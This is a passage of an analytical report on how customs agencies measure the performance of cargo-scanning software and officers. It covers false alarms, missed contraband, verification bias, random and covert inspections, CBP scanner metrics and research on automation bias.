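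The false-alarm rate a port can handle determines the threshold, and the threshold determines the miss rate, even if nobody decided how much contraband to let pass. If the port could handle a false-alarm rate of only 2 percent, instead of the 6 percent in the UCL test, it would have to raise the threshold and would miss more than 10 percent of the threats. How much more depends on how many threats scored between the old threshold and the new one. Jaccard and colleagues compared their networks at a fixed detection rate of 90 percent, but a port with limited staff needs to compare detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate.

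The AUC is even less useful for this purpose. Two of the UCL networks had similar AUCs, 0.95 and 0.97, but at 90 percent detection the first raised false alarms on 15 percent of innocent containers and the second on 6 percent. That is a difference of about 90,000 inspections per million containers.

The AUC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent. Rates within the port's limit of 2 percent can therefore contribute at most 0.02 to the AUC. Within that limit, one program could detect all the contraband and another none, even though their AUCs differed by 0.02 or less.

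#### Queues and second checks

An annual budget also doesn't show how much traffic varies by the hour. Bakshi, Flynn and Gans (2011), in *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports*, simulated inspections using a month of records from two of the world's largest container terminals. On average, 500 to 600 containers an hour arrived at each terminal, but the number could change fivefold from one hour to the next. If a terminal scanned every container, a false-alarm rate of 6 percent would produce about 33 false alarms in an average hour and far more in a busy one. Containers that wait too long for inspection may miss their ships, but to avoid queues entirely, the terminals would need about twice the inspection capacity that the average load requires.

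The American inspection programme at the time sent selected containers to a central facility for slow, high-energy scans. In the simulation, the programme's equipment could handle no more than 5 percent of US-bound traffic at the smaller terminal and 1.5 percent at the larger. Bakshi and colleagues found it more practical to scan every container quickly at the entrance and send only those that failed the first scan to a more sensitive scanner.

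A second check can cut false alarms sharply, but it also adds misses. Suppose the 60,084 flagged containers go through another test that detects 90 percent of the contraband among them and raises false alarms on 5 percent of innocent loads. False alarms fall from about 60,000 to 3,000, and the share of flagged containers that hold contraband rises to 2.6 percent, but finds fall from 90 to 81. This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. A second X-ray may fail on the same dense cargo as the first, whereas a dog relies on scent.

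#### Radiation alarms at American ports

CBP has already had to adjust alarm settings to suit its staff, though on radiation monitors rather than X-ray software. Granite, tiles and other harmless goods contain naturally radioactive material that sets off the monitors, and an officer has to resolve every alarm, according to a 2016 account by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre. The laboratory developed more selective settings. These reduced alarms by an average of 78 percent at seaports and 44 percent at land crossings, according to Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016).

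At some busy ports, the upgraded monitors still raised too many alarms for officers to do other work between them, according to GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016). A fall in alarms does not prove that the monitors still detect as much as before, but GAO describes the new settings as better at distinguishing harmless sources from threats, which could reduce false alarms without adding misses.

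DHS also wanted new equipment to produce fewer false alarms. In an earlier audit of planned monitors, GAO found that the department's criteria required only a marginal improvement in detecting certain nuclear materials but a large reduction in innocent alarms. However, GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) found that replacement monitors then being tested had higher nuisance-alarm rates than those already in use.

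### Choosing loads before the scan

Customs services can also raise the yield by scanning riskier loads. The next table shows the formula's results for the two UCL networks at different prevalence levels.

| Prevalence among scanned loads | Yield at 90% detection, 6% false alarms | Yield at 95% detection, 0.4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 19% |
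| 1 in 100 | 13% | 71% |

Rogers and colleagues criticise a method that flags anomalies in vehicle images. They conclude that its false-positive rate is probably extremely high, because an anomaly very rarely indicates a real threat. But the rarity of threats lowers the yield (the share of flagged vehicles that carry a threat), not the false-positive rate (the share of innocent vehicles that are flagged). Better targeting would therefore raise the yield even if the method still flagged the same share of innocent vehicles.

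About 12 million containers a year entered American seaports when the Congressional Budget Office published *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* (2016). U.S. Customs and Border Protection identified about 5 percent as high-risk and scanned them with X-rays or gamma rays. The agency opened a container if the image seemed to show something dangerous or did not match the manifest.

Suppose the same kind of selection picks 50,000 of the million containers in the earlier example, and these include half of the contraband. Prevalence among the scanned containers is then 1 in 1,000. The software finds 45 loads and raises about 3,000 false alarms, so the yield is ten times higher than when the customs service scanned everything. But the software misses five loads and another 50 are never scanned, so 55 loads of contraband get through instead of 10.

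It is hard to tell how well targeting works in practice. According to a CBP plan that GAO cites, more than 90 percent of drug seizures in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 came from scanning about 2 percent of passenger vehicles in secondary inspection. This suggests that officers chose those vehicles well, but the evidence is limited because a seizure requires a search and CBP scanned few vehicles that had not already aroused suspicion.

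As CBP moves its scanners ahead of the booth, it will scan more ordinary traffic, so a smaller share of the scanned vehicles should contain contraband. The yield may then fall too, even if officers and software work as well as before and find more contraband overall.

### The costs of delay, unloading and a miss

A guide from Cole International, a customs broker, gives its customers rough estimates of what inspections cost importers. If officers break the seal and look inside from the door, the inspection costs up to $350 plus transport and takes five to six days. A full search costs a couple of thousand dollars, and the importer pays for moving, unloading and reloading the goods and for keeping the container longer than planned.

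At $2,000 per search and a yield of 0.15 percent, importers would pay about $1.3 million for each load of contraband found. At a yield of 10 percent, they would pay $20,000. Neither figure includes officers' wages or the harm done if frequent false alarms lead officers to ignore alarms.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a miss would cause. On a simple view, an inspection pays off if the chance of contraband multiplied by the harm it would prevent exceeds the cost of the search:

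minimum chance = cost of search / harm prevented

If a search costs $2,000 and the contraband would do $100,000 of harm, the search is justified when the chance of finding it is at least 2 percent. For harm of $1 million, the minimum is 0.2 percent, slightly more than the yield in the example of a million containers. Bakshi and colleagues cite an estimate that a nuclear explosion in a port could cause losses of $55 billion to $220 billion. At the lower figure, a chance of 1 in 27 million would justify a search.

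Customs services therefore have good reason to set different thresholds for different kinds of contraband. A single threshold low enough for weapons would produce far too many searches for undeclared cosmetics. But the formula doesn't account for limits on how many containers a port can search. When staff are short, searching one container can mean missing contraband in another. If the software flagged every faint resemblance to a nuclear threat, officers could have no time left to look for drugs.

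False alarms and missed loads also affect different people. Importers and terminals notice every false alarm, and Henderson's slides list false positives as a key complaint of port operators. A missed load usually goes unnoticed, so nobody complains to the port about it. This imbalance in complaints creates pressure to raise the threshold.

The 2007 US law requiring scans of all US-bound containers at foreign ports allows for this problem. In the text published by the Senate Commerce Committee, one condition for postponement is that scanning systems lack a "sufficiently low false alarm rate for use in the supply chain". The clause sets no maximum rate. To choose one, the government would need to compare the cost of false alarms with the benefit of finding more contraband. In 2009, however, GAO found that CBP had not done a cost-benefit analysis that included wider economic costs, such as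 those borne abroad.

CBO later estimated that scanning every US-bound container at its foreign port would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years. CBP's existing imaging of about 5 percent of containers would cost about $1.3 billion over the same period. CBO could not say how much the extra scanning would reduce nuclear smuggling, partly because smugglers might switch to other routes.

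## Measuring misses when most containers are never opened

When officers open a flagged container and find only furniture, they can record a false alarm. If the software clears a container with cocaine inside, the container leaves the port and nobody records a miss. Customs services therefore know much more about their false alarms than about their misses. To learn about misses, they have to check containers that nobody had reason to suspect.

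### Why seizure records hide misses

Verification bias occurs when a test's result affects which cases people go on to check. At a port, officers mostly open containers that the software or a colleague has flagged, so most confirmed contraband comes from those containers.

Suppose a customs service scans a million containers, of which 100 carry contraband. The software flags 50 of those and 6 percent of the rest. Officers open every flagged container and find the contraband in all 50. They also open 1,000 unflagged containers because of tips or doubtful paperwork, and find contraband in one.

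| | Containers | With contraband | Opened | Contraband found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60,044 | 50 | 60,044 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 939,956 | 50 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 61,044 | 51 |

The software missed 50 percent of the contraband, but the miss rate calculated from the records is only 2 percent, because the software had flagged 50 of the 51 recorded finds. If officers had opened only flagged containers, the calculated rate would have been zero, however bad the software was.

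The general formula is:

apparent detection rate = d·v₁ / (d·v₁ + (1 − d)·v₀)

Here d is the true detection rate. Officers open a share v₁ of the contraband loads that the software flags and a share v₀ of those it misses. In the example, d is 0.5, v₁ is 1 and v₀ is 0.02, which gives an apparent rate of 98 percent. The apparent rate matches the true one only if officers open both groups equally often, or if the software misses everything or nothing.

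These records also distort the false-alarm rate. Of the 60,993 contraband-free containers that officers opened, the software had flagged 98 percent. Staff can easily correct this figure, because nearly all the unopened containers are contraband-free too. Dividing the 59,994 false alarms by roughly a million containers gives the true rate of 6 percent. Staff can't correct the miss rate this way, because nobody knows how many of the unopened containers hold contraband.

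A rise in seizures doesn't show how much was missed either. Australian customs seized 23,009 prohibited items from international mail in 2006–07 and 67,123 in 2012–13, and took the increase as a sign of better targeting. The Australian National Audit Office's report *Screening International Mail* used customs' own sampling data to estimate that customs had seized only about 13 percent of the prohibited imports that arrived by mail in 2012–13 and missed some 468,000. Customs had screened only about a quarter of the mail, so many of the missed items were probably never screened.

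### How many containers officers would have to open

Random openings remove the bias, because chance decides which containers officers check. The difficulty is the number of openings. If a share p of the cleared containers carry contraband, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a share p of cleared containers carry contraband, the chance of opening n of them and finding none falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n openings without a find, a customs service can say with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cleared containers carry contraband, officers would have to open 30,000 and find nothing.

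Even with that result, the 940,000 cleared containers in the example could hold 94 loads of contraband, at a rate of 1 in 10,000. With only 50 loads found among the flagged containers, the miss rate could be as high as 65 percent. In fact, 1 in 18,800 of the cleared containers carries contraband, so officers who opened 30,000 would have a one in five chance of finding nothing, even though the software had missed half the loads. To rule out ten or more missed loads, they would have to open about a quarter of the cleared containers and find nothing.

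Estimating the detection rate takes a different calculation. The number of contraband loads needed for a margin of error e is about:

n = 1.96² · d(1 − d) / e²

For a detection rate of 90 percent and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 138. To find that many by chance, officers would have to open the following numbers of containers, here with a cost of $2,000 for each full search, as in the previous section:

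| Prevalence | Random openings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 million | $2.8 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 138,000 | $276 million |
| 1 in 100 | 13,800 | $28 million |

A port that can inspect 20,000 containers a year would need 69 years to complete the inspections in the first row. Officers already open flagged containers, but at a false-alarm rate of 6 percent this would reduce the number of additional openings by only about 6 percent. Only about 14 of the 138 loads would be misses, and the estimate depends on finding them. Random inspection is therefore much more practical for common offences, such as undeclared goods, than for rare ones.

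These figures also assume that officers find everything in a container they open. GAO's *Cargo Imports* (1986) found that most physical examinations by American customs were superficial. Inspectors usually looked at one or two of the packages that were easiest to reach, and often let people from outside the customs service choose them. Practice may have changed a great deal since then, but missed contraband still raises the upper limit. If an inspection finds only half of the contraband, the limit after n clean openings is 6/n instead of 3/n, and officers have to open 60,000 containers to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

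### Random inspections in practice

CBP has used random inspections to estimate what its officers miss in passenger vehicles, rather than in containers. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) describes the programme, called Compliance Examination or COMPEX. A computer randomly selects vehicles that officers have already cleared, and officers then search them using a standard set of checks. CBP counts every violation they find as a miss and uses the results to estimate the total.

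For fiscal years 2015 to 2018, CBP reported that over 99 percent of private vehicles complied with the law. This figure mostly reflects travellers' behaviour, because if 0.5 percent of vehicles carry something illegal, compliance is 99.5 percent whether officers catch all of them or none. The agency's interception rate is more useful because it is the estimated share of major violations in private vehicles that officers catch. GAO pointed out that CBP had set its target for this rate below the level it had already reported in each of those four years.

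DHS also published estimates of undetected major infractions, which it defines as offences subject to criminal arrest. In a border security report with data for 2022, DHS calls COMPEX the best available source for these estimates, but acknowledges that the method assumes searches find every infraction and that they turn up too few cases to estimate how many people enter unlawfully. CBP says it can't search more travellers without holding up legitimate trade and travel. An earlier GAO audit, *Customs and INS* (2001), found that inspectors did not always follow the rules for choosing the sample or search thoroughly enough, so the results might not have been reliable.

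CBP suspended COMPEX at land crossings in March 2020, when traffic fell during the pandemic, and in February 2024 it was still suspended while the agency reviewed its method. CBP began placing scanners ahead of the inspection booth in 2020, so for at least the first years of that change it had no random sample for checking whether officers were missing less.

The Australian sampling programme had problems too. Customs aimed to check about 281,000 letters and 6,000 other items a year. But 88 percent of the other items belonged to one postal class, and about 70 percent came from a single category within that class, which was only a small part of the traffic. Customs told the auditors that it no longer trusted the data, and in March 2014 it said it had suspended the programme. The estimate that it seized 13 percent is therefore uncertain, though Australia's agriculture department had a similar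 result from a separate survey. The department's model had predicted that it would seize 72 percent of high-risk quarantine material in the mail, but ANAO put the actual share at around 19 percent.

Both countries have published estimates of what their inspections of mail and travellers miss, but these estimates do not include a miss rate for freight containers or image-analysis software.

### Cheaper ways to find misses

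Other methods need far fewer openings, but each leaves out some kinds of miss.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random physical inspection | The rate and type of misses in ordinary traffic | Contraband that the search itself fails to find |
| Covert test loads | The miss rate for the objects and loads tested | Misses of goods or methods that the testers did not include |
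| Threat image projection in live work | How often officers or software miss projected objects | Contraband that leaves no visible trace |
| Later seizures inland or from intelligence | Specific misses, including by unknown methods | The total number of misses |
| Re-reading old images after a seizure | Possible earlier misses of the same kind | Whether the suspicious loads really held contraband |

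#### Covert test loads

In a covert test, staff send a load with a known object through the port without telling the officers on duty. Because the testers know that each load contains the object, they need only 138 loads for the margin of five points, instead of 1.4 million containers opened at random. If the customs service records both the software's score and the officer's decision, it can also tell which of them missed the object.

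Real testing programmes are smaller. According to GAO, CBP analysed 34 tests of its scanning equipment from fiscal years 2013 and 2014, nine of them at land crossings, and another 33 from fiscal 2018. The public version of the audit omits the results because DHS considered them sensitive. Secrecy is understandable, since a list of weak ports would help smugglers, but outsiders cannot judge the scanners without the results. Even if officers had caught every object in the 33 tests from fiscal 2018, the true miss rate could still have been about 9 percent.

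Test results also depend on where the tests take place. According to GAO (2014), CBP carried out 144 covert operations with nuclear and radiological materials between fiscal years 2006 and 2013, at only 86 of 655 locations. Success rates differed between types of facility. CBP officials told GAO that the results could be used to assess the places tested, but not all American ports.

Covert tests are also of little use if nobody acts on the results. The department's inspector general found that CBP did not plan its tests comprehensively, use the results to fix weaknesses or share the lessons widely, according to HSToday's *OIG Finds Weaknesses in CBP’s Covert Testing*.

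#### Threat image projection in live work

Customs services can also use threat image projection to test officers and software during normal work. If CBP inserted an image of an object into one of every 1,000 scans, its average of 47,000 scans a day would give it about 140 test images in three days. The system would have to reveal the insertion as soon as the officer made a decision, so that nobody unloaded a truck to look for an object that wasn't there.

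The result depends on when the system inserts the projected object into the image. If it inserts the object before the software analyses the image, the test covers both the software and the officer. If it inserts the object afterwards, the software cannot flag it, and the test covers only the officer's search. In either case, the test leaves out the physical inspection. It also cannot measure misses of contraband that barely shows up in the scan, because the customs service would learn nothing about its staff from projecting an object that nobody could see.

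#### Later seizures and old images

Police sometimes find contraband inland after it has passed through a port, and can trace it back to a particular container or truck. Each such case is a confirmed miss, and may involve a smuggling method nobody had thought to test. But the number of cases depends on how hard the police look, and a count can wrongly include drugs that never passed through a port. The US Border Patrol made drug seizures in about 17,970 events at its inland checkpoints in fiscal years 2016 to 2020, according to GAO. Some of those drugs may have crossed the border away from any port or come from inside the country, so the total doesn't measure what port officers missed.

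Tips can also provide a rough estimate of the miss rate. Suppose officers open 138 loads because of tips and find contraband in all of them, and the software had flagged 110 before anyone acted on the tips. Its detection rate for these loads was about 80 percent, and its miss rate about 20 percent. The software played no part in choosing the loads, so the calculation avoids the bias in ordinary seizure records. These loads may still differ from others containing contraband, for example because informants know more about large organisations than about small ones.

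After a seizure, staff can search older images from the same importer, vehicle or route for similar signs of contraband. This takes little effort if the customs service has kept the images, and a new version of the software can search the whole archive. But the old loads are gone, so nobody can open them to check. People who know what they are looking for may also see it in loads that contain no contraband. Staff could reduce this problem by mixing the old images with images of loads known to contain none, and asking officers to read them all without knowing which are which.

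#### Estimates of total smuggling

Another approach compares seizures with an estimate of everything smugglers send. DHS divides CBP's cocaine seizures at ports, 26,229 kilograms in 2022, by an intelligence estimate of 1,187,000 kilograms available to enter the country, and gets 2.2 percent. The estimate includes cocaine on other routes, so the result does not mean that port officers missed 98 percent of the cocaine that passed them. The estimate is also based on uncertain figures for production, movement and consumption. Because the percentage is calculated by weight, one large seizure can change it even if officers catch the same number of loads.

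### When inspection results retrain the software

Inspection results can also serve as training data. Lithuanian customs enters the outcome of each physical inspection in DIRVA. According to the WTO, staff can later use these results to evaluate the system and train its models further. This gives developers confirmed labels from real traffic. But if officers open mainly the containers the software flags, the next version of the model will be trained on data with verification bias.

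Suppose the 100 loads of contraband in the earlier example involve two hiding methods, with 50 loads each. The software flags 45 loads of the first kind and five of the second. Officers open those 50, and developers add their images to the training data as contraband. If the developers assume all cleared containers are free of contraband, they also add 45 images of the second method with the label "normal". The new model therefore trains on nine wrong labels for every right one for that method, and will probably flag it even less often.

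The seizure records would not show the problem, because the software would still have flagged nearly everything officers found. If smugglers then switched to the second method, seizures would fall, and the customs service might conclude that smuggling had declined. Leaving unopened containers out of the training data would avoid the wrong labels, but the model would still have few examples of the second method.

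Random inspections break this loop because officers also open loads that the model scores low. If they opened a random 2 percent of the cleared containers, or about 18,800, they would expect to find one of the 50 missed loads. The customs service would multiply the number of finds by 50 to estimate the total, since each cleared container had a 1 in 50 chance of being opened. One image is too little to train a network, but it can show developers how the contraband was hidden. They can then search the archive for similar images, pack test loads or insert the object's image into other scans.

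Officers can find more misses with the same number of openings if they sample more heavily from groups where misses are more likely. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed loads are in the tenth of cleared containers with the highest scores. If officers made three-quarters of their 18,800 random openings in that tenth, they would expect about six finds instead of one. The customs service would have to record each container's chance of selection and weight the finds accordingly. It would also have to keep opening some containers with the lowest scores, because they could hold contraband hidden in a way the model was not trained to detect.

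Developers should set aside part of the random sample for testing and never train on that part. Whether DIRVA develops this feedback loop depends on how many low-scoring wagons Lithuanian officers open and how the developers label the rest.

### What CBP measures about its scanners

In 2015 CBP set three key performance parameters for its scanning equipment. DHS guidance describes such parameters as a system's most important requirements and as non-negotiable.

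1. Operational availability: the imaging systems should be available for use 95 percent of the time on average.
2. Inspection rate: CBP should inspect all commercial vehicles and containerised cargo that it designates as high-risk.
3. Examination: CBP should "maintain 100 percent inspection" of targeted containers, cargo and international mail.

In September 2025, GAO said that CBP had clearly defined and reported only the first parameter. The second used the undefined term "high-risk", and officials did not know what the third meant or how to measure it. CBP had set the parameters before these officials joined the programme. On the first parameter, large scanners were available 90 percent of the time in fiscal 2024, and 51 percent of them met the target.

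None of the three metrics counts missed contraband. Even if they were clearly defined, the second and third would show only how many of the selected loads CBP had inspected. An officer could overlook all the contraband in the images without changing any of the three results.

DHS agreed with the recommendation to define and report all the parameters. By January 2026, CBP had instead replaced the two unclear ones with mean downtime and mean time between failures. In June 2026, GAO reviewed four maintenance contracts and a draft document for buying new scanners, all of which included the new measures. GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented.

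The change gave CBP measures that it can calculate, but all three now concern whether the machines are running. If the time between failures counts only running time, the first measure even follows from the other two:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean downtime)

A scanner that runs for 19 days between failures and then takes one day to repair is available 95 percent of the time. Uptime and repair time are sensible measures for a maintenance contract, because the contractor controls repairs but not how well officers read images. They also matter for detection, since a broken scanner detects nothing. But CBP needs separate measures of what officers and software miss when the scanner works.

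CBP has had trouble recording even the condition of its scanners. The DHS inspector general found that 166 of 361 large scanners along the Mexican border had been out of order at some time between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, some for up to 344 days, according to *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The inspector general also found that CBP had not accurately recorded how much the scanners were used or whether they worked. GAO, by contrast, considered the availability data reliable enough for its audit, which used fiscal 2024 figures.

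Cargo figures have a similar gap. DHS reports how many potentially high-risk sea containers CBP has "reviewed, assessed, or scanned", but does not separate the three. DHS classes this count as an output metric, a measure of the agency's workload. It classes undetected infractions as an outcome metric, but its estimates of them cover only passengers and their vehicles, and stopped when CBP suspended the random searches.

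## Automation bias and related human errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. An officer who reads a scan image after the software has analysed it can also consider whether the software flagged it. This extra evidence can improve the officer's judgement or replace it. Psychologists have studied automation bias in people flying simulated aircraft, in radiologists, and in airport screeners who search X-ray images of bags while software marks possible explosives.

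### Omission and commission errors

In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction or warning from the aid without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it.

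An officer makes an omission error when they clear an image that shows a hidden package because the software did not flag it, which results in a miss. An officer makes a commission error when they refer a truck because the software has drawn a box around a spare wheel, even though the shape is plainly a wheel. This results in a false alarm and perhaps a wasted search.

The display can blur the distinction between omission and commission errors. If the screen shows no box, the officer has received no advice about the load. If it shows "low risk" and the officer clears a load containing contraband, the officer has followed wrong advice. This is closer to a commission error, even though the result is a miss.

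An officer can make a commission error by never looking at the other evidence, or by looking at it and giving it too little weight. A reminder to check the image could help in the first case but probably not in the second.

### Complacency, justified reliance, rare targets and distrust

Complacency means checking less because an automated system is also watching. The term describes how someone works, so an officer can be complacent without missing anything if no contraband comes through. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, notes that researchers have usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. It finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The boundary between complacency and automation bias is not settled. Wickens,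 Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, so they would classify Skitka's omission errors as complacency.

Relying on the software can also be justified. In the earlier example of a million containers, the software flagged 6 percent, and a flagged container was about 140 times as likely to carry contraband as an unflagged one. At a minute per image, officers would need about 1,000 hours to read all the flagged images and more than 15,000 to read the rest. An officer who spends most of the available time on flagged images is using the software sensibly, but will sometimes miss contraband in the others.

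This argument depends on knowing the software's miss rate, and customs services rarely know it. It also applies only to contraband that the software can detect, so a detector that rarely misses cars doesn't justify searching less carefully for cigarettes.

People miss rare targets even without software, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) cite several studies of this effect in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, warning that the unusually high share of prohibited items in their experiment may have made detection easier than at a real checkpoint. Someone who rarely finds anything may stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

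Wanting stronger evidence is partly reasonable. Suppose an officer wants to minimise the total cost of errors. The officer should refer a load if its image is more typical of contraband than of innocent cargo by at least this factor:

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the prevalence of contraband. If both errors are equally bad, the factor is 1 when half of all loads carry contraband and 9,999 when 1 in 10,000 does. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the 9,999 falls to about 20. Stopping the search early is harder to defend, because an officer who hasn't looked at part of the image has no evidence about that part.

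Airports counter the effect with threat image projection and covert tests, which raise the share of bags that appear to contain a prohibited item to about 2 to 4 percent, according to *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022).

Software can make the low-prevalence effect worse in the images it does not flag. In the example, prevalence was 1 in 10,000 among all containers but only about 1 in 94,000 among the unflagged ones, because the software had already flagged most of the contraband. An officer who reads only unflagged images for a month will see almost no contraband. Some misses that look like misplaced trust in the software may instead come from the low-prevalence effect.

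Distrust leads to the opposite error, as people who have seen many false alarms may start to ignore correct flags too. *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021), a summary in the newsletter of the Swiss training centre CASRA, calls this the cry-wolf effect. Researchers measure it by compliance, the share of flagged images that a person also judges suspicious. Reliance is the share of unflagged images that a person clears. Neither measure is good or bad in itself, since a perfect officer would show low compliance if most flags were wrong.

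### Who or what caused the miss?

If an officer clears an image that the software did not flag and police later find cocaine in the load, distrust of flags cannot directly explain the miss, because there was no flag to ignore. The other explanations remain possible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little signal in the scan | Officers cannot see the cocaine even when they know where it was |
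| Low-prevalence effect | Officers without the software miss it just as often in ordinary traffic |
| Omission error | Officers without the software find it more often in the same time |
| Complacency | The officer examined unflagged images less thoroughly than images read without the software |
| Justified reliance | The software rarely misses such loads, and the officer used the time for riskier ones |

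More than one description can apply to the same error. An omission error, for instance, may result from complacency, and an officer may also make one while following a policy that works well on average.

To find out whether the missing flag made a difference, the customs service would have to show the same image to many officers. In a hypothetical example, 100 officers read the image without software, mixed in with ordinary traffic, and 30 miss the cocaine. Another 100 read the same images with the software's results, which don't flag this load, and 50 miss it. The missing flag has then added 20 misses, and the other 30 would probably have happened anyway. Any one officer in the second group who missed the cocaine therefore has a 40 percent chance of having missed it because of the software, but nobody can determine whether that officer did.

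Asking officers which parts of a scan they checked isn't a reliable way to find out. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline pilots in simulated flights with automation failures, and found that when pilots described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. An officer may likewise sincerely recall checking the floor of a container without having done so. Records of which parts of the image the officer enlarged, and for how long, would be better evidence.

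### Students with an imperfect aid

Skitka's first experiment compared people working with and without an automated aid, which is the comparison needed for the cocaine case. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. One group also had the aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

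The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of the 100 events, no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six. The average numbers of correct responses were as follows. For the group without the aid, the figure for wrong prompts is the total minus the other two figures.

| Aid's prompt | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| None | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
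| Wrong | 6 | About 6 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 percent) of the six events for which it gave no prompt, while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3 percent) of the same events. (Another passage in the report implies 35 percent for the first group.) Nearly all of the first group's omissions therefore came from having the aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong prompts. Nine of the 39 students whose results the report analyses followed all six, and only one followed none.

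The same group still scored higher overall because the aid was usually right. The group gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events with correct prompts and lost about six on the 12 where the aid failed. If those rates held, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five, but the rates might change because people could watch a less reliable aid more closely.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed it too often. On average they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation does not show which came first.

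The task was less ambiguous than reading cargo images. A gauge was either in the red zone or not, so students without the aid made almost no errors on the critical events. An officer looking at a cluttered image cannot be as certain, and may have good reason to give the software more weight.

### Screeners who dismiss correct flags

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, an airport security study that Huegli summarised for CASRA, tested 122 professional screeners on realistic X-ray images with explosives-detection aids of varying quality. Screeners who already did well on their own gained little, while those who did less well gained a great deal from an aid that was good at telling bombs from harmless objects. But when the aid had a false-alarm rate of 20 percent and a yield of 30 percent, screeners ignored about half of its correct flags on bombs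 that were hard to recognise.

In 2022, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger looked more closely at difficult targets. They analysed the results of 98 screeners from an international airport, who had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 384 images, 48 of which contained a bomb, gun or knife built into an electronic device. One group saw the devices in trays without an aid, a second saw them in trays with an aid, and a third saw them inside packed bags with an aid. X-ray experts simulated the aid by placing red frames on 12 of the 16 bombs and on 34 images without a prohibited item. The screeners knew the aid's detection and false-alarm rates and had practised with feedback.

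The following table gives the share of images that the two aided groups judged suspicious.

| Image | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, flagged | 58% | 46% |
| Bomb, not flagged | 40% | 18% |
| No prohibited item, flagged | 13% | 8% |
| No prohibited item, not flagged | 9% | 3% |

Screeners ignored 42 percent of the correct flags in the easier condition, where the bombs were in trays, and 54 percent in the harder one, where they were in bags. They also missed 60 percent of the unflagged bombs in trays and 82 percent of those in bags. Overall, they found roughly half of the bombs in trays and two-fifths of those in bags, while the simulated software had flagged three-quarters. They would have found many more if they had sent everything it flagged to be searched.

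The screeners' judgement helped somewhat. Only 26 percent of the flags were correct, but about 60 to 70 percent of the flagged images that the screeners also judged suspicious contained a bomb. Such an increase would be very attractive to a port that can open few containers, but in achieving it the screeners discarded about half of the correct flags.

Huegli and colleagues interpret the ignored flags as a cry-wolf effect and the missed unflagged bombs as over-reliance on the aid. This would mean that the same screeners trusted the aid too little when it flagged a bag and too much when it did not. A simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern is that screeners pressed "OK" more often when they couldn't make out what was in a bag, whether or not the aid had flagged it. That would lower all four percentages in the right-hand column, and all four are lower, although the difference for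 wrongly flagged images was not statistically significant.

The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. It had no unaided group for devices inside bags, so it can't show how many of those bombs the screeners would have found on their own. It did have one for devices in trays, where the aided group found significantly more bombs but had nearly twice the false-alarm rate. Screeners missed 60 percent of the unflagged bombs in trays, so protection was poor when the aid failed to flag a bomb, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the screeners' misses the aid caused.

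Screeners who said on a questionnaire that they trusted the aid more were not significantly more likely to follow its flags or to clear unflagged images. A customs service therefore can't measure automation bias by asking officers how much they trust the software.

### Flags in the wrong place

Software can also flag a scan that contains contraband but mark the wrong object, an error researchers call a miscue. For example, it may put a box around a harmless machine part while the contraband lies elsewhere in the load.

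The 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues tested how miscues affect the search for other items. The researchers analysed results from 99 screeners, who each judged 534 bag images with an aid that looked only for bombs. In every group, the aid correctly flagged 48 of 64 bombs and placed 32 flags wrongly. In one group, all 32 wrong flags were on harmless bags. In another, they were on bags that contained a gun or knife away from the flagged spot, and a third group had 16 of each kind.

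The miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher in the two groups with miscues. In the group where all wrong flags were miscues, only half of the 32 knife images had one, so if the whole increase came from those images, their miss rate rose by about 16 points. Miscues had less effect on the detection of guns, which are easier to recognise. The researchers suggest that people may stop searching once they have dealt with the marked area, but this is a guess because they did not track eye movements. Every group had the aid, so the experiment does not compare aided with unaided screeners.

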